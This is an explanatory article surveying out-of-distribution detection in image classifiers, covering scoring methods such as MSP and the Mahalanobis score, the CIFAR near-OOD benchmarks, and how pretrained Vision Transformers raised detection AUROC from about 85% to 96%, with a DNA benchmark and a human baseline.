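# Large-scale pretraining and near-out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

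## The detection task and the methods in use before large-scale pretraining

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training set. An image classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will label a photograph of a horse as a cat or a dog, because it has no other labels. An OOD detector is an extra step that flags the horse as belonging to neither class. Researchers call images of the known classes in-distribution (ID) and images of any other class OOD. In the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that detection matters because a diagnostic system without it will mistake an unknown disease for a known one, and because a self-driving car should hand control to a person in a situation that its training did not cover.

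From 2016 on, researchers built specialised detectors for this task. These worked well when the unfamiliar images looked nothing like the training images, but much less well when the two looked similar. Between 2019 and 2021, networks first trained on very large general image collections outperformed those detectors by wide margins on the hard cases, often with the simplest scoring rules available. Researchers still disagree about what that result meant.

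Several related problems differ from OOD detection. Anomaly detection usually starts from normal examples without class labels, whereas an OOD detector accompanies a classifier with labelled classes. Misclassification detection is the task of finding a classifier's errors on ID images. Open set recognition, which overlaps most with OOD detection, requires a classifier to either name the correct known class or answer "unknown". In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) give the formal condition for OOD detection, which is that the ID and OOD datasets have no class label in common.

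### From image to softmax probability

A classification network processes an image in two stages. Its many layers first turn the pixels into a vector of numbers, the embedding, written $f(x)$ for an image $x$. A final layer then computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x)+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top f(x)+b_{c'})}$$

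Here $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for class $c$. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits gives the leading class a probability of 95%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. A slide by Shin, Tack and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Novelty Detection*, illustrates the same problem with a cat-and-dog classifier that is 99% confident about an image from outside its training data.

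### The CIFAR datasets, near and far

Most of the evidence in this field comes from two small datasets of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred, including mammals, fish, flowers, trees, vehicles and household devices. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a CIFAR-100 network learns from only 500 examples per class. The two datasets share no class, so researchers can train on one and use the other as outliers. "CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10" means the network trains on CIFAR-100 and must reject images from CIFAR-10.

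Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguished near-OOD tasks, where outliers meaningfully resemble the known classes, from far-OOD tasks, where the two are unrelated. In their medical example, a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses is near-OOD and a broken sensor is far-OOD. They argue that near-OOD cases are more common in practice. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 photographs are near-OOD and the digits in SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, are far-OOD.

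They also proposed a measure of nearness, the confusion log probability. It uses five networks trained on the ID and OOD classes together, with labels for both. The measure is the logarithm of the average probability that these networks assign to the ID classes when shown held-out OOD images. A higher value means that networks trained on the outlier classes still confuse them with the known ones, so the task is nearer. Winkens and colleagues report the range over individual outlier classes, which is −4.5 to −2.6 for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, a confusion of roughly 1% to 7% if the logarithm is natural. For CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 the range is −7.4 to −0.8, or from well under 0.1% to about 45%. That pair therefore mixes easy outliers with very hard ones. An orange or an oak tree resembles nothing in CIFAR-10, while a leopard looks much like a cat. For house numbers the confusion never exceeds about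 0.05%.

Nearly every method does worse with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers than with the two reversed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* that this is because CIFAR-100 has more training classes, but they don't test the explanation. The near/far split has since become standard. OpenOOD, the benchmark that many recent papers use, sorts its outlier datasets into near and far by their similarity to the in-distribution data (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*).

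Usually, the network trains only on ID images, and researchers use OOD images only to measure performance. Several well-known methods relax this rule. Some train the network on outliers that are not in the test, and others tune their settings on a sample of the OOD dataset used to test them.

### Measuring a detector

A detector computes a detection score for each image and rejects images that score below a chosen threshold. Here, a high score means that the image looks ID. Because the right threshold depends on the application, papers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing one. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD image scores lower than a random ID image.

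Suppose three ID images score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images score 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. The ID image at 0.95 scores higher than all three OOD images, and the other two ID images each score higher than the OOD images at 0.50 and 0.30. The ID image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible ID-OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of 78%. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same if the other group is treated as "positive" and the sign of every score is reversed. They also warn that AUROC is a poor guide when one group is far more common than the other, which is often the case in practice because outliers are rare.

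FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that classifies 95% of the positive group correctly. The choice of positive group does matter here. If ID images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. If OOD images are the positives, it is the share of ID images rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of OOD images. In the example, each group has only three images, so 95% has to mean all three. Accepting every ID image also accepts one of the three outliers (33%), while rejecting every outlier also rejects two of the three ID images (67%). Readers comparing FPR95 across papers therefore have to check which group each paper treats as positive.

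### Two simple scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the most obvious score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_c P(y=c\mid x)$$

MSP can work as a detection score even when networks are confident about noise, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and the top probability still tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. With photographs of scenes as outliers, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 network and 91% for a CIFAR-100 network. On random noise, the CIFAR-100 network's average top probability was 77%, but the AUROC was 88%. None of the image experiments paired the two CIFAR datasets. One language experiment gave a hint of the near-OOD problem. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text distinguished tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for blog posts, whose style is closer to newspaper writing.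 *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the MSP paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still describes MSP as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set the softmax layer aside and looked at the embedding itself. They computed the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely, and in which directions, training embeddings scatter around their class means. The Mahalanobis score of an image is then

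$$M(x)=\max_c\,-(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the usual scatter and negated so that a high score still means ID. The formula assumes that the embeddings of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same shape for every class. Under that assumption, the probability of each class given the embedding has exactly the softmax form, so an ordinary classifier's embeddings may plausibly fit it. Lee and colleagues supported the assumption by showing that classifying test images by the nearest class mean in this distance was no less accurate than using the softmax layer.

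An example with two-number embeddings shows how MSP and the Mahalanobis score can disagree. Suppose cat embeddings centre on (−2, 0) and dog embeddings on (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The matching softmax classifier has a logit gap of four times the first coordinate and ignores the second, which doesn't help separate cats from dogs. A horse whose embedding lands at (2, 6) has a logit gap of 8, so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 99.97%, the same as for a dog at the dog mean. However, the horse's squared Mahalanobis distance to the dog mean is 36, while real dogs average 2 and exceed 36 less than once in sixty million cases. An odd-looking dog at (0.25, 0) has an MSP of only 73% but a squared distance of about 3, which is normal for a dog. MSP therefore wrongly ranks this dog as more suspicious than the horse, while the Mahalanobis score ranks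 them correctly.

The example works only because the embedding kept the second coordinate. A network need not keep information that does not help separate its training classes, and Winkens and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network on points in a plane whose two classes differ along one axis only, and found that ordinary training can erase the other axis from the embedding. No score computed from that embedding can detect outliers that differ only along the missing axis. So a detector can fail because its score uses the embedding poorly or because the embedding lacks the necessary information, and the detectors of 2017 to 2020 divide roughly by which of these failures they address.

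### The specialised detectors

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax (temperature scaling) and slightly changes each input image to raise the top softmax probability. Together, the two steps widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. In the paper's headline result, ODIN cut the share of outliers wrongly accepted as ID from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images.

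Lee and colleagues borrowed nudging for the Mahalanobis score and also combined scores from several layers of the network. For a ResNet (a standard convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, AUROC was 89.9% for MSP, 96.7% for ODIN, 93.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 99.1% for the full version. They set the size of the nudge and the weight of each layer using 1,000 images from the ID dataset and 1,000 from the OOD dataset used in the test. They then repeated the tuning with artificially perturbed ID images in place of the OOD images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. ODIN fell from 93.9% to 72.0%, below the 79.5% of untuned MSP. Much of these detectors' advantage in that setting came from tuning on images from the test OOD dataset.

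Other methods changed the training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, adds a large set of known outliers to the training data. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) gives the objective as the usual classification loss on ID images plus a weighted penalty on outliers, which grows as the network's output departs from equal probabilities for all classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the target for every outlier is 1% per class. This trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, but the method needs suitable outliers, and Zhang and colleagues describe its gains as sensitive to the choice of outliers.

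Winkens and colleagues used contrastive training to get richer embeddings without any outliers. The method makes two altered copies of each training image (cropped differently, say, or with shifted colours). The loss pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes them away from those of all other images, including images of the same class. To minimize this loss, a network has to encode whatever distinguishes one picture from another, whether or not it separates the classes. They trained a wide ResNet-50 this way for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), added the ordinary classification loss for a further 100 or 200, and scored images with a variant of the Mahalanobis score that fits a separate covariance to each class. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 their network reached 78.3%, against 63.9% for the same network without contrastive training and without label smoothing (a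 softening of the training labels that tightens the class clusters). Using only one of the two gave between 72% and 74%. Among the worst remaining errors, a network trained on CIFAR-10, which includes automobiles and trucks, still mistook pickup trucks and buses for known classes. Shin and colleagues' group published another contrastive detector, CSI, in the same year.

Zhang and colleagues took a third approach with a model called OpenHybrid. One shared network produces an embedding, which feeds both a classifier and a flow. A flow is a type of model that reversibly transforms the embedding into a simple bell-shaped distribution, so it can compute how probable any given embedding is. That probability serves as the detection score. Both parts train together on the sum of the classification loss and the flow's loss. Earlier attempts had applied flows directly to pixels, and models trained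 on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues did not see this problem when they applied the flow to embeddings, though they say they cannot prove why. Training the classifier first and fitting the flow afterwards, instead of training them together, lowered the F-score (a combined measure of classification and rejection) on their CIFAR-10 open-set test from 0.865 to 0.791.

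### Where detection stood in 2020

The table gives AUROC in per cent. Winkens and colleagues compiled every row except the last, which gives Zhang and colleagues' own figures. The network architecture varies across rows, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Method | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Outliers used before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
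| MSP | 77.1 | 86.4 | 89.9 | none |
| ODIN | 77.2 | 85.8 | 96.7 | for tuning |
| Mahalanobis score | 77.5 | 88.2 | 99.1 | for tuning |
| Outlier exposure | 75.7 | 93.3 | 98.4 | for training |
| Contrastive training | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 | none |
| OpenHybrid | 85.6 | 95.1 | 99.8 | none |

Four years of work had cut the error on house numbers from ten points to almost nothing. Fort and colleagues likewise put the best far-OOD results with CIFAR-100 as the training set at close to 99%. Most of that work barely improved near-OOD detection. ODIN and the Mahalanobis score gained less than half a point over MSP, even with advance access to the outliers, and outlier exposure did worse than MSP. Progress on far outliers did not reliably carry over to near ones, and a method based on Gram matrices, which record how a network's internal features vary together, tied at 99.5% on house numbers but scored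 67.9% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the lowest figure in Winkens and colleagues' comparison.

The "around 85%" that Fort and colleagues quote as the state of the art before their own work is OpenHybrid's 85.6%. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a single paper, without the repeated runs that Zhang and colleagues averaged for their main experiments. They compared it only with outlier exposure at 75.7%, a figure they copied from the original publication. Winkens and colleagues, writing four months later, cite the hybrid model as concurrent work, leave it out of their table and claim the record at 78.3%. In 2020, then, most methods scored roughly in the high seventies on near-OOD detection, and one scored in the mid-eighties. Better scoring methods alone have not raised the results much since. In the near-OOD comparison that *RankOOD* (2025) reports with CIFAR-100 as the training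 set, MSP scores 80.3%, a temperature-scaled version 80.9% and RMDS, a later relative of the Mahalanobis score, 80.2%.

All of these networks learned only from CIFAR or, with outlier exposure, from CIFAR and a set of outliers. Winkens and colleagues concluded that near-OOD detection is closely tied to the general problem of learning good representations, and by 2020 the rest of computer vision had an easy way to obtain those. Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on the smaller dataset of interest, so the network starts with rich embeddings. The pretrained network is called the backbone, and any detection score can be computed from its outputs. The pretraining set that matters most here is ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of images in roughly 21,000 classes. The network is often a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts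 a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other through attention, whereas a ResNet applies small filters (convolutions) across the image. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using CIFAR-100, and raised the 85% to 96% with the Mahalanobis score. They kept to the rule against outliers in training, but applied it only to the fine-tuning images, so ImageNet-21k could contain any classes.

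## The experiments of 2019 to 2021

Researchers tested simple detection scores on pretrained image networks two years before Fort and colleagues reached 96%. The early tests used convolutional networks, and pretraining made no difference on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10.

### Pretrained convolutional networks

In 2018 He, Girshick and Dollár argued that pretraining on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, mostly saves time, because a network trained from scratch for long enough reaches the same accuracy. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika accepted this conclusion about accuracy in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), and measured pretraining's effect on other properties, including OOD detection.

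Their network was a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters in each layer. They pretrained it for 100 epochs on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, with the photographs shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Then they fine-tuned all its layers for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained the comparison network from scratch on the same CIFAR images for 100 epochs. They repeated the experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, after removing those 200 classes from the pretraining data. They always used MSP as the detection score and averaged every figure over five runs.

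The experiments tested each classifier on eight sets of outliers. Three were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (random pixels that take only two values) and blobs. Four others were one set of textures, one of house numbers and two of scenes. The last was the other CIFAR dataset or, for Tiny ImageNet, the ImageNet-21k classes that the 1,000-class version leaves out. The table gives average AUROCs and a few individual results, in per cent.

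| Trained on | Outliers | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of eight sets | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | average of eight sets | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 48.8 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | average of eight sets | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 67.4 |
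| Tiny ImageNet | other ImageNet-21k classes | 72.7 | 71.7 |

The CIFAR-100 average rose by almost 14 points, mostly because of two sets of random noise, Gaussian and Rademacher. On these, the network trained from scratch did about as well as guessing, while the pretrained one scored above 96%. Without them, the average rose only from 75.7% to 78.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, Gaussian noise accounted for the whole gain, and the average over the other seven sets stayed at about 75%. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which pretraining helped with every set of outliers, and the gains there were small.

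Pretraining made the classifier's confidence, its top softmax probability, much more accurate on CIFAR-100. Calibration error, the typical gap between a classifier's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, fell from 13.3 percentage points to 3.6. But the top softmax probability did not become any better at separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and other classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore removed 153 related classes from the pretraining data and repeated their tests on deliberately distorted images, mislabelled training data and unequal class sizes. The results barely changed, but the researchers did not report the same check for OOD detection. They recommended evaluating new robustness methods on pretrained networks, because pretraining alone sometimes beat methods designed for a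 specific problem.

### Text classifiers

The gains were much larger in language. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a range of models to label film reviews as positive or negative. They measured how well MSP separated the reviews from five other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The older models often did worse than chance. A model that only counts words had an AUROC of 17% on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about posts on topics such as motorcycles and computer hardware than about film reviews.

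Averaged over the five datasets, the older models scored between 49.3% and 72.5%, while pretrained transformers scored between 83.1% and 88.7%. One of these transformers was BERT, which learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. The amount of pretraining text cannot explain the gap by itself, because some of the older models used GloVe word vectors trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

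### Fine-tuning a Vision Transformer

Fort and colleagues brought pretrained transformers to near-OOD detection in images. They used two Vision Transformers whose weights were already public. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The other is a hybrid, in which a ResNet-50 processes the picture before the transformer does. For CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

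1. Take a network that has already trained on ImageNet-21k and give it a new final layer for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.
2. Continue training the whole network on the CIFAR-100 training images. Fort and colleagues left out data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) because the network generalised better and produced better embeddings without it.
3. Compute the embeddings of the CIFAR-100 training images, the mean of each class and the shared covariance matrix.
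4. Compute the Mahalanobis score and MSP for every test image in CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and calculate the AUROC of each score.

CIFAR-10 images are used only in the last step. The Mahalanobis score is the single-layer version, which omits the steps that Lee and colleagues had tuned on outliers. The fine-tuning ran on a processor available through Google Colab, a browser-based programming service, so most of the computation was in the pretraining, which others had already done.

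For comparison, three other networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k went through the same procedure. Two came from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large ResNets. BiT R50x1 has 50 layers of ordinary width, and BiT R101x3 has 101 layers that are three times as wide. The third, MLP-Mixer, cuts pictures into patches like a ViT but passes information between them through fully connected layers instead of attention. The table shows both directions of the CIFAR test, in per cent.

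| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 | 97.47 | 95.52 | 85.87 |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 | 97.36 | 94.55 | 85.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 | 98.10 | 98.42 | 97.68 |
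| ResNet-ViT hybrid | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 | 98.70 | 98.52 | 97.75 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 | 97.58 | 97.85 | 96.28 |

OpenHybrid, the previous best detector, scored 85.6%, which means it ranked about one in seven pairs of images in the wrong order. The ResNet-ViT hybrid with the Mahalanobis score misranked about one in 26. On the same network, even MSP, the oldest and simplest score, beat OpenHybrid by more than six points. When the work appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Fort and colleagues gave the main result as more than 96%. With the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets swapped, the ResNet-ViT hybrid reached 98.52%, compared with the 95.1% that Zhang and colleagues had reported.

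The BiT rows show that pretraining on ImageNet-21k was not enough by itself for strong detection. BiT R50x1 had an AUROC of 81.71% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, below OpenHybrid, which had no pretraining. BiT R101x3 classified CIFAR-100 images slightly more accurately than ViT-B/16, but its AUROC was more than five points lower. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, MSP on either BiT network scored between 85% and 86%, no better than the 86.4% that Winkens and colleagues listed for MSP without such pretraining. The Mahalanobis score on the same two networks was about ten points higher than MSP.

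Fort and colleagues suggested that architecture might explain the gap, since BiT is a ResNet. The MLP-Mixer result complicates any explanation based on attention, because MLP-Mixer has no attention and still scored within a point of the hybrid. Fort and colleagues concluded more cautiously that pretraining helps architectures like ViT and MLP-Mixer more than BiT. The networks also differ in size, and the main results have no error bars, so differences of a point or less in the table mean little. Labels in the pretraining data also mattered, as a ViT pretrained without labels scored 88.78%.

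There was less room to improve on far-OOD tests. The hybrid fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 97.80% on house numbers and 99.03% on textures, close to what the best specialised detectors already achieved. On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, its AUROC was 93.95%, which was higher than the 82% that Winkens and colleagues had reported but lower than its own AUROC on CIFAR-10.

Fort and colleagues showed what fine-tuning contributes by plotting two-dimensional embeddings of sunflowers and turtles, which are CIFAR-100 classes, and automobiles from CIFAR-10. In a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the groups overlap and the automobiles get low Mahalanobis distances. In the ViT before fine-tuning, the groups are distinct, but the Mahalanobis score still does not mark the automobiles as outliers. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the classes form tight clusters and the automobiles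 lie far from them. Fort and colleagues' intuition was that large-scale pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcut learning, or relying on superficial cues that happen to work on the training set.

### OODformer

Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues in Munich reached almost the same figures in *OODformer* (2021). They enlarged the CIFAR images to 224 by 224 pixels, fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 for 50 epochs, and computed a Mahalanobis score from its final embedding. They used a separate covariance matrix for each class, whereas Fort and colleagues had used a shared one. The score gave an AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, compared with 88.9% and 97.7% for MSP. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, their baseline, a ResNet-50 without pretraining, reached 73.7% with the Mahalanobis score and 69.3% with MSP.

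They present this as a gain of 17.8 points over the previous best on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, which they put at 78.3%. Their comparison leaves out OpenHybrid, which scored 85.6%. The gain over OpenHybrid is 10.5 points.

Koner and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes, including ResNets that, unlike their baseline, were pretrained. The smaller transformers are versions of DeiT, a relative of ViT trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. Koner and colleagues give ViT's pretraining data as ImageNet-21k in one place and plain ImageNet in another. The table gives results, in per cent, for networks trained or fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

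| Network | Pretrained | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 95.4 | 87.5 |
| ResNet-101 | no | 95.7 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 97.1 | 89.9 |
| ResNet-101 | yes | 98.0 | 90.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | yes | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| DeiT-Small | yes | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| ViT-Base | yes | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| ViT-Large | yes | 98.8 | 99.1 |

Pretraining raised the ResNets' AUROC by only two or three points, about as much as in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 two years earlier. DeiT-Tiny, which has about 5 million parameters, is as accurate as the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but its AUROC is seven points higher. Making the ResNets deeper barely helped, whereas each larger transformer scored better than the last.

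Koner and colleagues attributed the difference to attention and illustrated this with attention maps. The network's attention fell mostly on the truck in a photograph of a truck, but mostly on the sky and water in a photograph of a mountain, which belongs to no CIFAR-10 class. The maps are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because a network without attention might separate the same images equally well. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, nearly did so in Fort and colleagues' experiments.

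Koner and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, and scored 99.9% with dog photographs as outliers and 99.7% with birds. This is a weaker test than the CIFAR pairs because ImageNet is also one of the networks' pretraining sets. The researchers then trained the network on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. The average AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 94.3% for CSI, the contrastive detector from Shin and colleagues' group, which had no pretraining, so pretraining added only about a point and a half on this task.

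### A few known outliers

Fort and colleagues then asked how much a handful of known outliers would improve detection. The setting is realistic, since a team can often collect a few examples of the inputs its classifier fails to reject. Unlike the original outlier exposure, their method, few-shot outlier exposure, leaves the network's embeddings unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top of them.

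This classifier has an output for every known class and one for every outlier class. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, that makes 110 outputs. The detection score is the total probability that it assigns to the $K$ known classes:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{K}P(y=c\mid x)$$

If the classifier gives a photograph of an automobile a 30% chance of being some CIFAR-100 class and a 70% chance of being some CIFAR-10 class, the score is 0.30. Since there are far fewer outlier images than ID images, the training procedure repeats each outlier image many times. The number of repeats is

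$$\Gamma=\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{out}}}\cdot\frac{O}{K}$$

where $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of ID and outlier training images and $O$ is the number of outlier classes. With 50,000 CIFAR-100 images and one image from each CIFAR-10 class, $\Gamma$ is 5,000 × 0.1 = 500. Each outlier image then counts as much as the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class.

The table shows AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, using the ResNet-ViT hybrid with and without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

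| Images per CIFAR-10 class | Pretrained only | Pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73 | 98.70 |
| 2 | 92.94 | 99.02 |
| 3 | 93.25 | 99.16 |
| 10 | 95.73 | 99.46 |
| 100 | 97.70 | 99.67 |

Ten outlier images, one from each CIFAR-10 class, cut the remaining error from 3.8% to 1.3%. Fine-tuning on the ID classes mattered more than the number of outliers, since one image per class with fine-tuning gave a better result than a hundred per class without it. Fort and colleagues also found that merging all the outliers into a single class made little difference after fine-tuning, but that separate labels were more useful without fine-tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, one outlier image from each CIFAR-100 class raised the AUROC from 98.52% to 98.96%.

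These figures are not directly comparable with the 96.23% in the main table. The ten images come from CIFAR-10's training set and the test outliers come from its test set, so the classifier has examples of every kind of outlier in the test. In the original outlier exposure experiments, the training and test outliers were different. The few-shot results show how easily a classifier can learn to reject a kind of outlier that someone has already identified, which is useful to a team that keeps retraining its system. They are weak evidence of how well it would reject outliers that nobody has seen. Fort and colleagues also tried supplying even less information. CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images, reached 94.68% when given only the names of the classes.

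### Bacterial DNA

To see whether the result held outside images, Fort and colleagues turned to DNA sequences. They used a benchmark for detecting unknown bacteria that Ren, Liu and colleagues had introduced in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). Identifying the bacteria in a blood sample from their DNA can help diagnose infections, but an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier of known bacteria will often encounter unknown ones. The benchmark divides the classes by discovery date. Ten classes discovered before 2011 are ID, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are outliers for tuning, and 60 discovered after 2016 are outliers for the test. Each input is a string of 250 letters, each of them A, C, G or T.

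This is a near-OOD problem, because the old and new classes are interlaced on the same family tree. For one baseline, Ren and colleagues trained a model to predict each letter of an ID sequence from the letters before it, and used the probability that it assigned to a whole sequence as the detection score. The AUROC was only 62.6%. The cause turned out to be the share of letters that are G or C, which varies widely between bacteria and strongly affects the probability regardless of whether the class is known. To correct for this, they trained a background model on copies of the same sequences with randomly changed letters. The changes destroy most of the patterns specific to the known bacteria but leave much of the general composition. The score is then the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

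$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log p_{\theta}(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. Whatever both models capture equally well cancels out. The AUROC rose to 75.5%. The same correction raised the AUROC from 9.5% to about 93% for an image model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

Fort and colleagues applied BERT's pretraining method to this benchmark. They hid 15% of the letters in each sequence and trained a transformer to predict them. It predicted 48% of the hidden letters correctly, compared with about 25% expected by chance. They then fine-tuned it to classify sequences into the ten known classes. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of a convolutional network trained only on the labelled sequences.

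| Network | Accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 85.93 | 64.75 | 65.84 |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.84 | 77.49 | 73.53 |

Fort and colleagues describe their result as raising the state of the art from 66% to 77%, but the 66% is the best earlier result for MSP. Two years earlier, on the same benchmark, Ren and colleagues reported 69.7% for an adapted version of ODIN and 75.5% for the likelihood ratio, so the gain over the best published method was about two points. The comparison also includes no transformer trained without pretraining, so the effect of pretraining can't be separated from that of the architecture.

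The image networks were pretrained on a general collection of photographs, but this transformer was pretrained on data from the benchmark itself. It used the training sequences without their labels and the validation sequences, which include some of the bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. None of the 60 test classes was in the pretraining data.

As with images, some outliers were easier to detect than others. Fort and colleagues measured the genetic distance from each of the 60 test classes to the nearest known class. With the convolutional network, this distance had no relation to the Mahalanobis AUROC and only a weak one to the MSP AUROC. With the pretrained transformer, the relation was clearer, and more distant classes were easier to detect. A few known outliers helped here too. The AUROC was 84.36% with one sequence from each of the 60 test classes and 88.49% with a hundred from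 each.

### Human performance and the remaining errors

An AUROC of 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. Fort and colleagues found no existing figure for human performance, so they wrote a small program and took the test themselves. The program showed 20 random images at a time, drawn in roughly equal numbers from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, and the player clicked every image that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The player knew the class names but had not studied any training images. Over three sessions in April 2021, covering 3,780 images in total, the AUROCs were 96.14%, 95.67% and 96.03%, with an average of 95.90% weighted by the number of images.

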